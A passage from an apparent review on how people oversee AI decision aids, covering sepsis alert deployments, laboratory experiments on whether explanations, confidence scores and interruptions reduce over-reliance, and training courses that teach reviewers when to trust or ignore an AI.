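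The events at Duke support both sides. Without being told to, nurses began opening the patient's full record before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The doctors evidently wanted reasons, and the nurses had to compile them by hand. But these were reasons to suspect sepsis, not explanations of how the model had calculated its score, and they seem to have been enough for the doctor to decide. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even if model outputs don't, and that connecting the outputs to the decisions takes a lot of work.

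Duke's approach also depends on sound reliability tests. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used competitor, looked accurate when it could use data from a patient's whole stay. In a test on 77,000 patients, much of this accuracy came after doctors had already begun tests or treatment, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

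Sepsis Watch also used doctors' actions as inputs, including antibiotics and orders for lactate tests. A doctor might order a test on a hunch, see the risk score rise as a result, and take the alert as independent support for the hunch. A line such as "score rose after you ordered a lactate test" would prevent this. A general warning on the label would help too, but the doctor would have to remember it at the right moment.

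Stars and written reasons don't help with patients the system misses, because no alert appears. TREWS failed to flag 18% of patients with sepsis, or 1,772 people. Staff can catch these cases only if they keep looking for sepsis themselves, so training has to make clear that a patient without an alert may still have it.

Duke's priorities seem right for an alert that prompts a quick check by someone who can examine the patient. Good instructions help with every patient, including those without an alert. Giving the reasons for an alert also helps when staff disagree with it or when it may only reflect their own actions.

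### Later evaluations

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) have since tested Sepsis Watch outside Duke in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, using records from Summa Health, a community health system. The data covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The model performed strongly, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* notes that this is still uncommon for sepsis models at new sites. The result supports the claim that the model has been tested and is reliable, but it doesn't show what nurses do with its predictions.

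Evidence that Sepsis Watch helped patients is thinner. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built it, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with the national three-hour treatment standard after the launch. The team's own baseline must use a different measure, because it shows 51% of patients already receiving the three main items on time, and doubling that would exceed 100%. Better compliance may not save lives either, since CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* cites a systematic review that found no evidence linking compliance to lower mortality. The registry entry for Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the study as completed, but Duke does not seem to have published the system's effect on deaths.

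A randomised trial in Thailand offers better evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. In 2026, Nahass and colleagues studied a broader alert for deteriorating patients that called the rapid response team automatically. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises their results, which linked the automatic calls to more team visits and fewer deaths. Both studies tested the alert and the response together, so they can't show whether giving staff reasons for each alert would have improved the results.

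The question may become harder as alerts come earlier. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* reported in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved TREWS. Its lead developer, Suchi Saria, stressed the value of screening patients before a doctor suspects sepsis. But the version that Henry and colleagues studied raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, partly because doctors wanted something they could verify. If an alert arrives before there is anything to see at the bedside, an examination can't show whether it is right. Clinicians who were asked what would persuade them to act on such an alert suggested trial evidence, or seeing that patients whose alerts they had dismissed turned out to have sepsis.

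## Laboratory experiments: do reasons help people catch AI errors?

None of the sepsis studies compared staff who saw reasons for an alert with staff who didn't. Researchers can easily make this comparison in a laboratory, because they decide which AI answers will be wrong and who sees an explanation. In one of the largest laboratory experiments, explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

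### Highlighted words and short arguments

In many early experiments, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI will look helpful in a test like that. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well.

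The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in law school admission tests, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. Some versions also gave reasons for the AI's second choice. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

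On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also did not clearly improve accuracy more than the confidence score did.

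In experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. When one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand to improve the explanations, more people called the AI's help useful, but they were no more accurate.

Fluent explanations written by language models may have the same effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which people relied on the AI more when they saw such explanations. Much of the increase came from cases the AI got wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

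The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most people could spot these errors without help, and the experiment told them after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. One participant stopped taking its advice after it gave two wrong answers.

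### What a confidence score can do

Everyone who had the AI's help in this experiment saw its confidence score, so the results can't show how much the score itself contributed. But the score could help a reviewer with time to read only half the cases closely choose which half. The researchers split each set of 50 reviews at the middle confidence value, about 89%. The AI was wrong about seven of the 25 reviews below that value and only one of the 25 above it.

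This worked because the researchers had first recalibrated the confidence scores, which were unreliable in their raw form. Of the 409 participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned the score, and about a quarter of those had a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI. Only 17 of the 409 said they had used an explanation to check the AI's reasoning.

The researchers also tried an adaptive display, which showed arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low and only for the AI's answer when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one, and the score doesn't flag errors the AI makes with high confidence. Raees and Papangelis include displays of AI uncertainty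 among the measures that had no clear effect on appropriate reliance.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

Explanations did help people reject wrong answers in some of the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

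The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

The researchers then gave another 170 people the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawn route. They did no better than people who had no explanation, although the directions contained the same information as the drawing.

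Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefit. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, and people solve the problem themselves or check the answer when the likely benefit seems worth the effort. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving. A small maze is easy to solve, so a drawn route saves little work. In a large maze, following a coloured line is far quicker than searching for the exit, but following a long list of directions is not. The researchers think many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

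Their account also predicts that people will check more when being right matters more. In a further experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching every error is worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. An employer that sets a target for files per hour also affects whether checking is worthwhile, because each minute spent checking makes the target harder to meet.

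The account is plausible, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a line through a wall, which is an unmistakable error. In Bansal's beer reviews, by contrast, the highlighted words were in the text and were positive, even when the review as a whole was negative.

### Can the person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They compare solving a maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Finding a way out may mean trying every path, but a person can check a proposed route just by following it.

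Someone who traces a drawn route to the exit without crossing a wall has proved that the exit is correct. They don't need to know how the AI works or whether it really found the exit that way, so for this purpose the explanation doesn't have to be faithful. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because there might be another route to it.

A risk score with five weighted factors is much harder to verify. Suppose a claims handler sees a fraud score of 14, with these reasons:

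| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Garage appears in earlier fraud cases | 5 |
| New policy | 4 |
| Second claim this year | 2 |
| Claim reported late | 2 |
| No witness | 1 |

The system flags any claim that scores 10 or more. The handler can check the addition and each of the five facts. If the garage turns out to be a different business with a similar name, the score falls to 9 and the flag disappears. The list accounts for the score completely and accurately, but even if all five facts are right, the handler still doesn't know whether the claim is fraudulent, because honest people also buy new policies and report accidents late.

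Fok and Weld's argument needs a qualification, because a list of factors can expose a wrong input, like the missing family histories in Allegheny County, even though it can't confirm the conclusion. To check the conclusion, the handler needs evidence about the claim itself. A note that the photograph of the damage also appeared in a claim last year would be far more useful than the points.

Feature lists can also mislead reviewers in two ways that Fok and Weld describe. A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because the AI gives a believable reason for it, or reject a right answer because the AI gives a bad one. Even a reviewer who avoids both mistakes may have to work out the answer from scratch, in which case the explanation saves no time.

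As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. One of the five successes also looks doubtful, because Bansal's team, which included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same quiz experiment among those where the AI was better on its own.

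Some predictions can't be verified when the reviewer has to decide. An AI may recommend approving two loan applicants with identical files, and then one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both recommendations over-relied on the AI only in the second case, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely than the officer to be right, given what was known at the time. An employer that scores its reviewers on later outcomes should allow for the errors of this kind that even an excellent reviewer will miss.

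### Making people decide first, wait or ask

Another approach is to keep the explanation and change when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are interruptions meant to make people think before they accept an answer. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave figures to justify them, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

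Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
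| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions cut over-reliance by a quarter, one of the clearest improvements in this research. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people caught more of the AI's errors and also rejected more of its good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and about 67% of the time with the interruptions. The course that made people more suspicious (see "The arithmetic of review") involved the same trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people who had the interruptions still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion.

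The interruptions also take time. A 30-second wait on each of forty files adds 20 minutes to a handler's day. Participants rated the versions with interruptions as more complex, and those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the interruptions clearly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

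If letting an error through is much worse than rejecting good advice, this trade-off may be worthwhile. It would make most sense to interrupt reviewers only when an error is likely or would do serious harm, and low confidence scores could help identify these cases.

### Partial explanations

Leaving out part of an explanation may make it easier to check. In one of the maze experiments, the drawn route stopped at the first wall it hit. People who saw this partial route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but not clearly fewer than people who saw the full route. Another version showed the full route and coloured everything beyond the wall blue, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Only 16 people saw the partial route and 15 saw the version with blue, and both displays depended on software that already had the location of the error.

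Other researchers have left out reasons the user would not find relevant. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that highlighted only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. People agreed with the AI more often overall but relied on it less when it was wrong. This is promising, but showing people only the reasons they already believe could make it harder for them to notice a mistake they share with the AI.

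### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built software that predicts which wrong option a person will probably prefer and explains why the AI's choice is better (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*).

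Participants recommended one of seven exercises for invented people, such as a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that people often do it in groups. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which builds more muscle but does less for flexibility.

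To produce this, the software used one model of an expert's choices and another of untrained people's choices. It scored the AI's suggestion and the likely human choice on each aspect, such as intensity or flexibility, and subtracted one from the other:

difference on aspect j = wⱼ × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Here wⱼ is the weight the expert model gives to that aspect. A positive difference favours the AI's choice, and a negative one favours the human choice. The explanation leaves out any aspect where the difference is zero. A language model then turned the remaining differences into sentences.

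The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their version of the AI or without one, and then five more alone. People who had seen contrastive explanations had learned something about choosing exercises. They got 47% of the last five questions right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had never had the AI.

Contrastive explanations did not help people catch more of the AI's errors. People accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation, and their overall accuracy was about the same. The design made it hard for contrastive explanations to help, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was even worse. In another version, people chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, so deciding first did not help them catch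 errors. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. The researchers suspect that direct criticism of someone's answer is especially persuasive.

Contrastive explanations may still help reviewers in the long run, since people who know the work better should catch more errors. But the final test came right after the practice, so it is unknown whether the learning lasts. To help reviewers catch errors now, it may be better to give them arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people who saw evidence for and against a claim relied less on the AI's wrong answers.

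### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
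|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

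People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was more accurate alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination clearly did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There also seemed to be a gain from combining people and AI on creative tasks such as writing, but it could be due to chance.

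On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to performance. They may still have an effect, because an explanation that leads people to accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, can leave overall performance unchanged, as Bansal's did. The experiments also varied widely, so displays that work well in particular jobs may not show up in the average.

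The same researchers published a larger synthesis in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

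This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. That is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but the gains could come from people accepting more answers from a good AI, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. A single experiment can isolate an explanation's effect more directly. For example, the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed the AI's answer and its explanation in separate stages. Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results on both 2026 comparisons, so it may be worth giving reviewers only the parts of a case that they judge better than the software does.

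### From paid volunteers to professionals

Bansal's volunteers spent about 17 seconds on each review, and the researchers had removed ambiguous reviews so that every answer was clearly right or wrong. Child protection screeners and fraud analysts get ambiguous cases too, and they may know things that aren't on the screen, which gives them a way to catch errors that most volunteers lacked. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

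Professionals don't necessarily do better, however. The fraud analysts and most of the clinicians in earlier sections didn't become clearly better at catching errors when they saw reasons. Professionals have more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, but they also have queues to clear and targets to meet, and the cost-benefit account doesn't predict which will matter more.

Short experiments are least informative about rare errors. The AI in these experiments was wrong 16% to 35% of the time, so volunteers saw a mistake every few minutes. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases might go a week without seeing a mistake, and a 20-minute test can't show whether the reviewer would still be reading the explanations when an error appeared.

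## Training experiments: teaching people when to rely on the AI

When a system is rarely wrong, a course can show reviewers more of its errors in an hour than they would see in a month of work. Courses can also teach how AI works in general or warn about automation bias, and this general material is cheaper because it can be reused for any system. In the few experiments on training, practice on one system's successes and failures looks the most promising, although it hasn't always helped.

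### What learners ask for

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its "point of view", such as whether it graded tumours more severely than a colleague would. The answers can change a decision. If the developers tuned a system to miss as few cancers as possible, it will raise more false alarms, and a pathologist who knows this can give less weight to a borderline positive.

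Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*. The participants found accuracy figures insufficient on their own and also wanted benchmarks to compare them with, an account of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system out.

A general course on AI can't meet these requests because it isn't about any particular system. A summary sheet like Duke's "Model Facts" label can meet some of them, but it gives reviewers no practice.

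### Turning past cases into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that builds a short course from past cases. The researchers first record how often people get the cases right on their own and when they choose to use the AI's answer before any training.

The software then looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where people should change how they use the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases end up close together. For each possible region, it tries out two rules, "use the AI's answer" and "ignore the AI", and adds up the errors that each would prevent:

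gain from a region = Σ (error with present habits − error under the rule)

The sum covers every case in the region, and each error counts as 1. The software keeps a region if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too big, and the same rule suits most of the cases in it.

Suppose an insurer knows the truth about 200 past claims, 100 for private cars and 100 for commercial vans. Untrained handlers follow the AI on half the claims of each type, but they don't know on which claims they should follow it.

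| Claims | AI right | Handlers right alone | Right with present habits | Better rule | Right under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private cars | 95 | 85 | 90 | Use the AI's answer | 95 |
| 100 commercial vans | 60 | 80 | 70 | Ignore the AI | 80 |
| All 200 | 155 | 165 | 160 | | 175 |

The gain is 5 for cars and 10 for vans. Handlers who followed both rules would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the AI alone and 82.5% for handlers alone. A warning that made them ignore the AI on every claim would leave them at 82.5%.

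The figure for vans is based on the assumption that a handler who ignores the AI does as well as one who never saw its answer. That assumption is probably optimistic, because in the experiment with photographs of meals, people who had seen a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who hadn't.

Next, a language model describes each region in words. It receives 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a first description. The software looks for cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside that don't, and sends them back for the language model to revise its description. One region consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions listed cars only when there were some. After the software supplied a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model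 eventually produced "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

Learners start with a few practice cases and a card that lists the AI's inputs, training data and accuracy. Each region is then a lesson:

1. The learner decides one case from the region, with the AI's answer available.
2. The learner finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was.
3. The learner reads the description of the region, the rule, and how often people and the AI are right there, and can browse more examples.

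At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Where the lessons worked

In an earlier version of the course, learners described the regions themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this version on 150 online workers, who answered questions about short passages. They could write their own answer or hand the question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 first worked through nine teaching examples and wrote down a lesson from each. Another group of 50 had no teaching but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answers during the test.

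The two groups scored about the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100, for how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Only 25 of the 50 taught participants had learned the right lessons, such as the AI being good at questions about soccer. Those 25 scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. Ability may explain some of that difference, since people who can work out the AI's weak topics may also be better at answering questions. Even the successful learners often ignored their own rules. They scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI, although following the rules should have brought them close to 100.

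Because so many learners had misunderstood the regions, the 2023 version described them to learners. The researchers tested it on two tasks, with about 50 online participants in each condition. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. During the test, some participants saw on-screen recommendations that reminded them of the rule whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

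| Condition | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Simpler lessons | 80.4% | not tested |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, enough to beat both the AI and people working alone. People also decided about two seconds faster. On the academic questions, the lessons made no difference. People who saw only the recommendations did about five points worse than people who got neither lessons nor recommendations, though that difference could be due to chance.

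Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons failed on the second task partly because the AI performed so much better than the participants. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that it couldn't settle the question, so people already had a sign of when to doubt it.

The traffic-light result is one of the best for any kind of training, but it's unclear how much the regions contributed. The simpler lessons included practice and feedback but no descriptions, and used regions from a different method. They raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the 2.2-point difference between the two courses could also be due to chance, so ordinary practice with feedback may explain much of the improvement.

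Everyone in the experiment saw the card, including people who had no lessons. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% with one to four and 86% with none. Participants had to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so they couldn't know which figure applied. The "no cars" region, where the AI was right 83% of the time, is more useful because people can recognise it before they know the answer. A claims handler can likewise recognise a commercial van, but couldn't use a region such as "claims that turn out to be honest" because they don't yet know which claims are honest.

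### General lessons and warnings

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors, chosen at random, a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. These students and a control group who didn't get the text then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text didn't significantly reduce this, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations, apparently because they had learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes but not how to find them.

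Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify geometric shapes using AI advice that got worse during the experiment. Warning participants to be sceptical tended to make their performance worse, according to *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a report from the researchers' own centre, TRR 318.

The same lesson can affect people differently. In an experiment with 249 participants, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used a tutorial to show people that the AI's advice could be wrong. Those who had overestimated their own ability relied on the AI more sensibly as a result, but the tutorial may have harmed those who had underestimated theirs. An employer could identify the two groups by asking staff to estimate their score on a set of past cases, then comparing the estimate with the actual score. Asking staff how much they know about AI may be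 less helpful. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

A general course with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

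Two days later, pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike the ones they had practised on. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

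Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better. They accepted good prompts almost as often as pupils who hadn't attended, so they don't seem to have simply become more suspicious.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the 76 who remained may have been unusually conscientious. The test also mostly measured how pupils handled a conversation with a chatbot. A reviewer given a finished score can't get a better answer by rephrasing a question, and would need to practise checking evidence instead.

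### Trained physicians and wrong advice

A much longer course still left physicians vulnerable to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

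Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in short vignettes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual medical resources. The researchers randomly chose half the physicians to receive deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, graded the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

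Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the altered-advice group. These averages cover all six patients, and even the altered-advice group received unaltered advice for three of them. If the errors did not harm the diagnoses of those three, physicians scored about 28 points lower on the patients for whom the advice was wrong.

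NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians avoided its errors simply by not using it. The trial can't establish whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. Still, the results show that an employer can't treat 20 hours of AI training as proof that its staff will catch serious errors.

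Simply making physicians more sceptical would also have a drawback. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, trained physicians scored 71.4% when they could use a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so those physicians were already failing to make full use of its good advice.

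In a follow-up to their first trial, Qazi and colleagues tested help given at the moment of decision. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they gave 72 trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

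That is a useful gain, and it didn't require the physicians to remember anything from a course. But the same display may help less at work. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, the others may make it too, and the light could be green despite the error.

### Practising on planted errors

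Reviewers can learn to trust an AI too much if they practice only on cases it gets right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

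| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much starting with them affected the results. Still, a software demonstration in which the AI gets everything right starts people off in a similar way, and it would be a poor introduction for a new reviewer.

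*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training for overseers include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Business Standard reports that some employers already do this. For example, a loan officer may receive a misleading risk recommendation, or a human resources manager may receive a biased shortlist. They have to identify the problem, justify stepping in and document their reasoning. Medical schools are trying similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

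The onboarding experiments support this sort of practice indirectly, since learners saw the AI fail and got immediate feedback. But no trial yet seems to have tested whether professionals who practise on planted errors go on to review real cases better than colleagues who don't.

Employers could also plant errors in everyday work, both to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many errors they catch. No trial has tested this recommendation either, and it may lead reviewers to doubt correct outputs. If the AI is wrong once in 200 cases and the employer adds one planted error to each day's 40 files, reviewers will see errors about 3% of the time instead of 0.5%. Because real errors are this rare, overriding one more correct output in every 200 would cancel the benefit of catching every real error.

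Employers can reduce the risk by telling staff the system's real error rate and revealing each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided. The planted errors should resemble ones the system actually makes, or reviewers will learn to recognize them as planted. The software also has to remove each planted flag before it can delay anyone's claim.

### After the course

Reviewers keep learning from the AI after the course ends, and they may learn to accept whatever it produces. Most trials can't detect this. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of AI assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They propose measuring several effects separately. Invented figures for four groups of claims handlers on their hundredth day of work illustrate these effects.

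| Handlers | Accuracy on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 80% |
| Get the AI for the first time today | 88% |
| Have had the AI every day | 83% |
| Had the AI for 99 days and lose it today | 76% |

The immediate effect of the AI, the only one a short trial would measure, is a gain of 8 points (88 − 80). The habituation effect, which is the effect of long use on people who still have the AI, is a loss of 5 points (83 − 88). Together they give the overall effect, a gain of 3 points. The "skilling effect", which compares handlers who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, is here a loss of 4 points (76 − 80).

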